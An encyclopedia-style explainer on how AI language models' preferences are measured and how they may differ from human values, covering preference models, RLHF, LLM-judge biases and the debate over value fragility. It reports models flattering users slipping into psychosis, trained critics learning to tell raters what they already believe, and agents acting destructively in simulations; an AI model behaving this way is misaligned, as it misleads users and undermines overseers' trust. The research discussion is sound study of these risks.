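# AI preferences that differ from human ones, and what value learning can do about them

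## What it means for an AI to value things differently from people

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely show preferences when they pick the better of two drafts, grade other models' answers, recommend a product or, when working as agents, decide what to do next. People make the same kinds of choices and often agree with the models. When they disagree, the model may simply be wrong, or its choice may depend on a trait of the options that people tend to overlook. Researchers try to measure and explain these disagreements. In value learning, a related line of work, researchers infer values from people's behaviour, choices or judgements and use the result to guide an AI.

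Researchers can describe an AI's preferences without assuming it has feelings, just as an economist can describe what a shopper prefers without a theory of the shopper's inner life. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) records what twenty language models choose and takes no position on whether they experience anything.

### From choices to scores

Most experiments use a forced choice, in which the chooser sees two options and must name one. The chooser's preferences over a set of options are complete if, for any two, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When preferences meet both conditions, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call such preferences coherent in *Utility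 Engineering*. They add that only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 describes a ranking just as well as 1, 2, 300.

Real choosers waver. Ask a person or a model the same question ten times and the answers may split seven to three. That split is useful, because it shows how far apart two options are, which a bare ranking cannot. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a score U and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

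P(A over B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. To fit the model, a researcher looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With two options, this means solving the formula for the score gap. If someone chooses A over B 73 times in 100, A's score is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

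Many studies report the results in Elo points, the scale that chess players know. The conversion is

Elo = U × 400 / ln(10)

which makes one unit of U worth about 174 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. When Wang and colleagues report that the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type of question typically exceeds 600 points, they are describing a chooser that takes the favourite about 97% of the time.

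Mazeika and colleagues use a different formula, the Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an option as a draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the chooser in effect draws one value per option and takes the larger. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

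where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Say the means lie one unit apart. If both variances are 0.5, the chooser takes A 84% of the time; if both are 2, only 69%. So the Thurstonian version can record that judgements of one option are firm and judgements of another erratic, while Bradley-Terry has a single number per option to work with. Both models place all options on one line. If a chooser's answers go round in a circle, neither can reproduce them, and for that reason Mazeika and colleagues read a good fit as a sign of coherence.

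### How human comparisons train a reward model

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey worried that an agent built to maximise a specific reward might do so in ways that depart from what people value. He proposed instead to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent would then choose actions by their expected value over the whole pool. For example, an assistant unsure whether its user cares more about speed or accuracy would weigh both possibilities by their probability, and update those probabilities as evidence came in.

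The technique that developers actually adopted, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is simpler. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it so that the chosen answer scores above the rejected one. The penalty for each pair is

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

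This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with r in place of U, and the model trained with it is called a reward model. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model scores correctly by one unit and 1.31 for a pair it scores wrongly by one unit, so mistakes influence training the most.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the early standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers started with a base model, a language model trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. They used about 10,000 examples to teach it to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. Each round of training made high-scoring answers more likely, and a penalty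 kept the language model from drifting far from its starting point. Developers call all training after the base model post-training, and current recipes for it have many more stages. The standard reward model is a single best guess at a utility function, rather than the range of candidates Dewey wanted.

That guess also rests on an unstated decision about whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the result depends on who took part and on how the fitting procedure combines their choices. Suppose 60 people in 100 always choose A over B and the other 40 always choose B. A reward model fitted to the pooled data gives A a lead of 0.41. It would give the same lead if all 100 people leaned slightly towards A, each choosing it 60% of the time. In the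 first case, a model that chose A 60% of the time would match the pooled data exactly but behave like none of the people.

### Scores, verdicts and choices

A headline such as "AI prefers longer answers" might be based on a reward model's scores, an LLM judge's verdicts, or a model's own choices. The evidence suggests that these three should be kept separate, though writers often treat them as the same.

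A reward model is a fitted estimate of human comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating it as a language model's own values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that its scores also partly reflect the base model it was built from. A language model trained with a reward model does not necessarily adopt the reward model's ranking, either. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined RLHF and direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both struggled to make a language model assign higher probability to the preferred text than to the dispreferred one, even for pairs in the training data.

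An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person. A typical prompt tells it to be impartial and lists criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so its verdict applies a standard that someone else chose. A model can also apply a standard when grading that it doesn't meet when writing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this with ten frontier models and 491 concepts. In each test, a model was asked to produce something with a required property and then, in a separate prompt, to judge whether its output had that property. For lists of true examples of a concept, agreement averaged 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The concepts were things like Bayes' rule, not matters of taste, so the result bears on preference only indirectly, but it does show that inferring a model's conduct from its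 verdicts is risky.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same moral dilemma: whether an act is morally acceptable, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests what the model does instead of asking it. The model first reads about a situation in the third person and judges what is right. A matched prompt then puts it in that situation, and the researchers log what it does. They call the difference between its judgment and its behavior the judgment-action gap. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. The survey reports that some models that scored well on tests of moral judgment acted destructively in simulated settings with conflicting goals or social pressure.

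### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, what people say they would choose when the answer has no consequences, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that have consequences for the chooser. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collect stated preferences, asking models to compare outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot.

The distinction has been awkward to apply to language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's general principles as stated preferences and its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed ones. Wang and colleagues object that a detailed scenario is still hypothetical, since a model that says it would divert a runaway trolley doesn't actually divert one. In their own experiments, the model names an option on the first line of its reply and then has to carry out that task. For example,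 if it chooses to alphabetise a list of 160 words rather than a list of 80, it must then alphabetise the 160. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but the model had no information about the cutoff when it chose.

Alphabetising may not be a burden to a model in the way that spending money is to a shopper. Still, the model's answer in this design affects what happens next, unlike an answer to a hypothetical trolley problem.

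The measured gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices also depends partly on which answers the questions allow. A forced choice between two options doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one or from indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested what happens when models may decline to choose. It compared preferences stated in answer to abstract questions with "revealed" ones, a term it uses loosely for choices in detailed scenarios. Allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions filtered out weak comparisons, and the remaining stated preferences matched the forced scenario choices much better. When the scenarios allowed neutral answers too, many models kept answering that it depends or that the options were equal, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

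*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts people's revealed preferences with their ideal ones, meaning what they would want if they were rational and well informed. The two can differ because of habit, ignorance or lack of money, and how far anyone can infer values from choices is also disputed.

### Cycles and position bias

An intransitive cycle occurs when a chooser takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers measure how often this happens by sampling triples of options and calculating the share that form cycles. As a baseline, a chooser with no preferences that tosses a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

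In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM judges comparing answers from three models preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo produced these cycles in about 4% of cases when the models differed clearly in quality and about 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them in 21% to 23% of cases however far apart the models were, which is close to the rate for random choices. Many leaderboards compare every model against one fixed baseline, so if the judge's preferences are circular, changing the baseline changes the ranking.

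Some cycles come from position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question. A judge that always picks the first option will produce a perfect cycle if it sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, even though it has no view about any of them. Real judges are less extreme, though sometimes not by much. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. When the answers swapped places, the verdict should have switched between "first" and "second", but it failed to in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The bias depends on the judge as well as the test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini, but the GPT-4.1-mini lead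 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Verdicts that change with the order are also less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) checked four judges against reference answers. The judges agreed with the reference 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the verdict was the same in both orders, while a single verdict agreed 47% to 51% of the time on pairs where it changed.

There are two common corrections. One is to ask in both orders, then either average the results or, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, record a tie when the answers conflict. The other is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Wang and colleagues add a term α to the Bradley-Terry formula:

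P(first-shown option) = sigmoid(U(first) − U(second) + α)

A positive α means the model favours whichever option comes first. The largest α measured was 964 Elo points, for Llama 3.3 70B choosing between professional tasks. This means odds of 257 to 1 for the first option when the two are otherwise equal. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options more fully.

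Either correction can make a chooser look more consistent than it is. Averaging over both orders makes a judge that always picks the first option look exactly indifferent, even though each of its choices was decisive. Wang and colleagues remove position bias from their scores but leave it in when they count cycles, because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever their cause. Position bias doesn't explain every cycle, since Xu and colleagues asked every question in both orders and still found the cycles described above.

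### Three ways for preferences to differ

Suppose now that a person and a model have both answered enough questions for a researcher to fit scores to each. It helps to write an option's score as a weighted sum of its traits:

U = weight 1 × trait 1 + weight 2 × trait 2 + …

A feature weight is how much a trait raises or lowers the score. Two evaluators may consider the same traits but weight them differently. For example, both may care about accuracy and brevity, but one would give up more accuracy for a shorter answer.

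Alternatively, one evaluator may not detect a trait at all. A reader who doesn't know a programming language cannot see that a piece of code leaks memory, and a model that receives only a transcript cannot hear a speaker's tone. The fitted scores give a weight of zero both to traits that someone never noticed and to traits they noticed but dismissed. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to point the trait out and ask again. If the choices change, the person had overlooked it. Any claim that an AI responds to something people miss needs this step, because people may have noticed the trait and not cared about it.

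Finally, two evaluators may rank everything identically while one has stronger preferences between the options. If a model's scores are three times a person's, then when the person picks an option 73% of the time, the model picks it 95% of the time. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) gave many models the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and measured how much each trait of a group, such as its size, shifted the choice to spare it. Some models reversed human priorities, while others favored the same traits as people but disproportionately strongly.

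When a preference looks exaggerated, the large fitted gap between options can mean that the chooser cares a great deal or only that it answers very consistently. A developer can make a language model nearly deterministic by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. The model then chooses even a slightly preferred option nearly 100% of the time, although its ranking of the options stays the same.

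These differences are easy to miss, as an invented example shows. A person scores answers by clarity alone, with a weight of 1. A model gives clarity the same weight but adds 0.5 for every citation. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into the percentage chance that one is preferred to the other.

| First answer (clarity, citations) | Second answer | Person's score gap | Person picks first | Model's score gap | Model picks first |
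|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 73% | 1.5 | 82% |
| (2, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |

On the first pair, the person and the model prefer the same answer, and the model prefers it slightly more strongly. On the second pair, the person still takes the clear answer 73% of the time, while the model takes the vague answer with four citations 73% of the time. Somebody who saw only pairs like the first, in which the clearer answer has one more citation for each extra point of clarity, could wrongly diagnose exaggerated gaps, because caring about clarity 1.5 times as much as the person does would explain all of the model's choices on those pairs.

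The reversal happens whenever the less clear answer has more than two extra citations for each point of clarity it lacks. Such pairs may be rare in ordinary writing, because authors who take care over clarity often take care over sources too. If 95 pairs in 100 resemble the first row, the person and the model favour the same answer in 95% of cases despite their different weights. Agreement on ordinary cases therefore does not show that the weights are equal. The difference starts to matter when a person or training process finds that adding citations is easier than improving clarity.

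## Whether AI values should be expected to resemble human values

Hidden differences in feature weights could be trivial or enormous, and researchers were arguing about which to expect well before they had capable language models to measure. Some predict that a trained AI will pursue goals that people find strange and pointless, while others expect a system that learns from human writing and judgements to value roughly what people value. The dispute is mostly about terminal values, the things a chooser wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else.

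### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the first prediction its best-known form in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. It argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures no human could understand, but he thinks the future would most likely be dull without this inheritance.

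Yudkowsky argues by removing one value at a time from an otherwise complete set. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about the feelings people enjoy but not about whether those feelings correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had not. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. The essay claims that more than one such omission would be ruinous, but not that every one would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most harm, and suggests that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those three.

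One objection is that any intelligent system needs something like boredom, or it will get stuck repeating the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's reply appeals to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A diner in a new town gains by trying several restaurants, but each trial means giving up a meal at the best one found so far. Once fairly sure which is best, the diner gains little by trying others. An agent that explores only to find the best option will therefore explore for a while, then stop and repeat its favourite. Many people would still want a change, a desire Yudkowsky regards as an accident of human evolution.

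These examples all involve a mind that controls nearly everything and pushes its favourite outcome as far as it will go. A person with ordinary power who doesn't mind repetition just eats the same lunch every day. So the fragility thesis is about very powerful AI. Whether training would lose an important value needs a separate argument.

### What training selects for

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by comparing AI training with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, starts with squirrels, which are more likely to survive the winter and breed if they hoard nuts. Natural selection could in principle have produced a squirrel that wanted to pass on its genes and stored food as part of a plan, but that squirrel would have needed a brain able to understand winter, eating and mating.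 An urge to hoard also worked and was much easier to evolve.

Human taste developed the same way. In the ancestral environment, sweet foods tended to be high in calories, and calories helped people survive, so a liking for sweetness was useful enough. Then people invented new foods. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the book's example that people tend to prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, which has more calories. Some people choose sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

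Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance, works in a similar way. It strengthens whatever produces good behaviour in training. Many different drives can produce the same behaviour there, and gradient descent tends to find the ones that are easiest to build. Their main example is the difference between doing what helps a person and doing what makes the person say it helped. Ordinary training data is consistent with both drives. The supplement cites flattery as a case where the two have already led to different behaviour. Developers often rewarded models for pleasing users, and some models kept flattering people who were slipping into psychosis.

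In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), Simon Skade restates the argument using a simplified chatbot. One component, the critic, learns to predict how a human rater will score each possible reply, and the chatbot sends the replies that the critic rates highly. Because the critic has access to the system's beliefs about the world, it could learn to mark down replies that contradict those beliefs, which would be a basic form of honesty. But the system also has beliefs about what the rater thinks is true, and the critic could just as easily learn to mark down replies that contradict those.

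Suppose the rater is right about 95 questions in 100. On those 95, the rules "be honest" and "tell raters what they already believe" predict the same scores. On the other five, the true answer gets a low score and the rater's mistaken answer gets a high one. The second rule predicts the scores better overall, so more training strengthens it and weakens honesty. Any predictable mistake in human feedback creates the same pressure.

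Skade adds that "do what the human wants" sounds simple in English but may be harder for a network to represent than "do what the human will approve of". The critic might learn a patchwork of patterns that happen to predict reward rather than any clean human concept. Even a critic that had learned genuine helpfulness would have to extend it to questions no user ever asked, such as what to do with the matter in a galaxy. Skade thinks this would require something like coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to aim for what people would want if they were wiser and had more time to reflect, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Developers also can't safely test how an AI behaves once it could take over, because they couldn't correct it if the test went badly.

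The critic in Skade's toy chatbot starts from scratch, while the language model behind a real chatbot starts from an enormous amount of human reasoning. Skade thinks that this probably helps explain why current models are mostly nice, but that the effect may fade as developers do more reinforcement learning. Skade leaves open whether imperfect values would be catastrophic or would only mean losing some of what people care about.

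### When a missing value is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out a mathematical version of the fragility argument. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can act only through a robot (the paper's term for any AI agent) and gives it a proxy utility function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

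Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure. The table shows one path the system could take if each attribute has a minimum of zero. The starting numbers are illustrative.

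| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps the designers at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then keeps raising them past the best point and leaves the designers slightly worse off than when they started.

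The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy will eventually reduce the person's utility to or below any given level, however low.

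A case with two attributes shows why the compactness condition matters. Suppose the robot can convert one unit of the second attribute into one unit of the first, and the proxy includes only the first. If the person values every unit of both equally, U = s₁ + s₂, the condition fails and the trades do no harm however long they continue. But suppose each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, as with U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂). Starting from zero of each, utility falls from −2 to −3.1 after one unit has moved, to −20.1 after three and to −148.4 after five. The first attribute is soon so plentiful that more of it adds almost nothing, while each further loss of the second lowers utility by more than the last.

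Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the relevant quantity sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The compactness condition holds, under some technical assumptions, if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually falls to zero. People's preferences often show diminishing returns of this kind, which suggests the theorem is relevant in practice.

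The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy can then be a real gain, but the robot must protect a long list of things that nobody wrote down. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let it work for a short time and then name them again. Each round helps as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the person's revisions. Developers do replace their reward models, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed proxy is harsher than current practice.

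It is also harsher because the theorem is about attributes that the proxy leaves out altogether, whereas a reward model might include an attribute but give it too little weight. If the proxy in the recommender example gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight instead of none, the system would end with about 6.3 each of revenue and engagement and 3.2 each of diversity and well-being. True utility would be 19.0, against a possible maximum of 20.

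Small errors are not always so harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a large reward M for reaching its terminal goal and then has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose the proxy mistakenly grants M/20 for every step the agent spends at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal one. If each success takes 100 steps, pursuing the terminal goal earns about M/100 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns five times as much, so the agent stays there and never reaches the terminal goal. The harm from a wrong weight therefore depends on whether it only shifts the balance between good things or makes staying at an instrumental goal more rewarding than pursuing the terminal one.

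### Reasons to expect resemblance

Much of the case for human-like values starts from objections to the evolution analogy. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Quintin Pope argues that AI training resembles the way a person learns values over a lifetime more than the way evolution shaped the species. There is also more evidence about lifetime learning, since billions of people have gone through it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for ice cream because ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment. AI developers, however, can penalise behaviour they don't want, and their models learn about human values directly from the training data.

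*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a better comparison than wild animals because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and what to reward. Over thousands of years, dogs developed lower stress hormone levels than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts every weight in a network directly instead of relying on useful random mutations. But it concedes that the friendliness of dogs is limited evidence, because a superintelligent dog might fill the world with thriving dogs and ideal owners, leaving no place for actual humans.

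Yudkowsky and Soares answer the comparison with human learning in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their online supplement. They suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as templates. Imagining another person's pain sets off some of the same reactions as feeling it, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no human brain to use as a template, so it must learn about people from the outside and need not acquire sympathy in the process. Skade makes a similar point about honesty. Most humans find it unpleasant just to imagine other people's disapproval, so they hesitate to lie even when nobody will find out. Developers don't know how to give an AI the same reaction.

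This weakens the comparison with human learning, though it doesn't restore the one with evolution. As the selective breeding essay points out, human brains also reward people for bullying and cheating, and developers can leave those rewards out. But developers can penalise only what they notice, and after training an AI will meet options they never thought of, just as people eventually came across ice cream. Their main advantage is that they can retrain the model once they see the problem. How much this helps depends on whether problems appear while the AI is still easy to correct.

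The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a different reason for optimism. It holds that many kinds of minds, human and artificial, will describe the world with roughly the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. Predicting what a gas will do requires its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule, so any good predictor has reason to find those quantities. Skade gives trees as another example, since an alien studying Earth would probably group them together too.

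If "honesty" and "harm" are natural concepts in this sense, developers may only need to connect an AI's choices to concepts it already has, which is easier than building human values from scratch. Skade accepts the hypothesis for many concepts but doubts that it covers all the important ones. Love and laughter may depend on circuits in the human brain. Kindness and helpfulness may be simple enough for an AI to learn but still less natural to it than to people. A much more capable AI may also rely on concepts that people lack, just as physics students today use "voltage", a concept nobody had five hundred years ago.

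Language models have a more direct link to human concepts, because they learn from human text. To predict what people write, a model has to track what they find cruel, funny or unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and her predictions would get worse if she did. A model can likewise learn to imitate millions of different writers on demand without becoming like any of them, so in their view a kind reply from a model is an imitation.

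The example shows that an accurate predictor need not resemble the people it predicts, but it doesn't show that resemblance is unlikely. Unlike drunkenness, a preference for kindness would not interfere with prediction. Post-training also makes one pattern of responses the model's default, whereas the actress stops acting drunk when the show ends. If a preference is a disposition to choose, then a model that chose the kind option in every situation would have a preference for kindness, whatever was going on inside it. The practical question is whether there are situations in which the model would stop choosing that option.

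### Understanding a value and acting on it

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened part of the case for expecting AIs to have strange values. When people described a situation to it, the model could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as they could. On Barnett's reading, earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to specify any function that ranked outcomes roughly as humans do, and developers now had something close to one. Barnett concluded that one hard part of the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, but did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the values it could describe.

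The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without being motivated by it, and that training produces understanding much more readily than motivation. Training a system to predict well keeps correcting its false beliefs about chemistry, because they cause bad predictions, probably in biology and medicine too. But a system that understands human welfare perfectly without caring about it will predict just as well as one that cares. Acquiring half of a set of human values also creates no pressure to acquire the other half, whereas general skill at reasoning tends to improve performance on many tasks at once.

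Critics answer that developers can create the missing pressure. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then a model with the wrong preferences loses reward just as a model with false beliefs does. The corrections can also become finer over time. A model that has learned never to lie would next lose reward for refusing to mislead a murderer about where the victim is hiding. The critics seem right about any situation that developers can include in training and judge correctly. But such training doesn't help where developers reward the wrong answer, as with Skade's mistaken rater, or where the situation never comes up in training.

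Flattery shows how hard it is to settle from examples whether AI values will resemble human ones, because the same flattering reply could come from a model that learned a goal its developers didn't intend or from one that faithfully learned a bad goal they trained into it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat flattery as a proxy drive that the developers never intended. The selective breeding essay notes that models often recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently guide the user away from it, which suggests that training can tie a concept to a model's behaviour. The essay attributes cases where a model endorses the delusion to developers also training models to be enjoyable to talk to.

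### Ideal priorities in 75 models

Researchers can at least compare the stated values of models and people. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, asked 75 models and 376 adults in the United States to rate, from 0 to 10, how important various qualities are in an AI that functions optimally. The survey had twelve items, two for each of six themes that the researchers had drawn from 11 models' descriptions of such an AI. "Agency" here means a strong form of self-direction, including choosing goals beyond the AI's original programming.

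| Theme | Models' average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

People rated the other five themes 3.5 points above agency on average. For the models, the gap was 7.5 points. Lau and colleagues scored each model's match to the human averages with the formula

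fidelity = r × 1 / (1 + RMSE)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings and RMSE is the typical size of the differences between them, after subtracting each set's own average. A model therefore loses points for getting the pattern wrong and also for stretching it. The averages in the table have a correlation of 0.98 and an RMSE of 1.56, which gives a fidelity of 0.38.

The quarter of models with the lowest fidelity still had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human ratings. They exaggerated differences, rating agency 8.9 points below the rest, compared with 5.5 points in the best-matching quarter. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 ranked near the bottom and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, ranked first, so the weaker matches were not the less capable models.

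Lau and colleagues conclude that the weaker matches kept the human ordering and overstated the gaps. That is true of agency, which people and models both put last, but not of the other five themes. On average, people put adaptive capacity first and performance fifth, while the models put ethics and responsibility first and performance third. Without agency, the correlation between the two columns of the table drops from 0.98 to 0.04. The five human averages lie within 0.73 points of one another, so the respondents may not have had a firm ordering for the models to match.

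The result for agency shouldn't carry much weight either. The items described an AI that sets its own purpose, which is likely to get low ratings, and the researchers asked the models to answer "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user". Three-quarters of the models had higher fidelity than the median human respondent, but individuals have quirks that disappear in an average, and a model that gives stereotyped answers will tend to be close to that average.

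Most importantly, the study measured stated priorities for an ideal AI rather than revealed preferences. Someone who expects AIs to have strange values would also expect a well-trained model to give the approved answers to these questions, so the results are consistent with both human-like and strange values.

### An observation that would separate the predictions

A better test would use cases where something people value conflicts with the proxy that usually accompanies it. In Skade's example, these are the questions that the rater gets wrong. A researcher could choose a subject that the model's post-training did not cover, find questions on which most users hold a false belief that the model can identify as false, and let the model's answer decide something that matters to the user. They would also need to convince the model that nobody will rate the answer, since otherwise it might be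 honest only because it expects a check. A model that values honesty should give the true answer, while one that has learned to tell people what they already believe should repeat their mistake.

One such result would be weak evidence about far more capable systems, so the test would have to be repeated as models improved and had more options to choose from. Agreement between models would not be enough to show that their values resemble human ones, because they could all converge on the same non-human value. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more capable models with more options should depart further from what well-informed people endorse, much as human diets departed from nutrition once people could make ice cream. If values learned from human text and feedback do resemble human ones, models should stay close to those people's judgements even on options that no trainer scored.

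## The view that models already have preferences of their own

A test of honesty covers a single value, but researchers can also ask a model to compare hundreds of unrelated things, such as kayaks, elections and asteroid strikes, and check whether its answers fit on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that the answers of large models mostly do, and concluded that these models have value systems of their own. There would be little reason to expect this consistency if the models had only picked up scattered opinions from their training text. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view a year and a half later, after giving models a choice of tasks and making them do the one they picked.

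### One scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including some that happen to the model, such as receiving $500,000 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and some that happen in the world, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid causing devastation, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed 23 models, 18 of them open-source, two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times and always used both orders.

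Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose the most useful ones. It began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted the Thurstonian model to the answers. It then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had rarely come up, and refitted the scores after each batch. Comparing outcomes with similar scores is more informative because the answer is harder to predict from the existing scores.

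The scores were then tested on answers that had not been used to fit them, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also more decisive and more consistent. Cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

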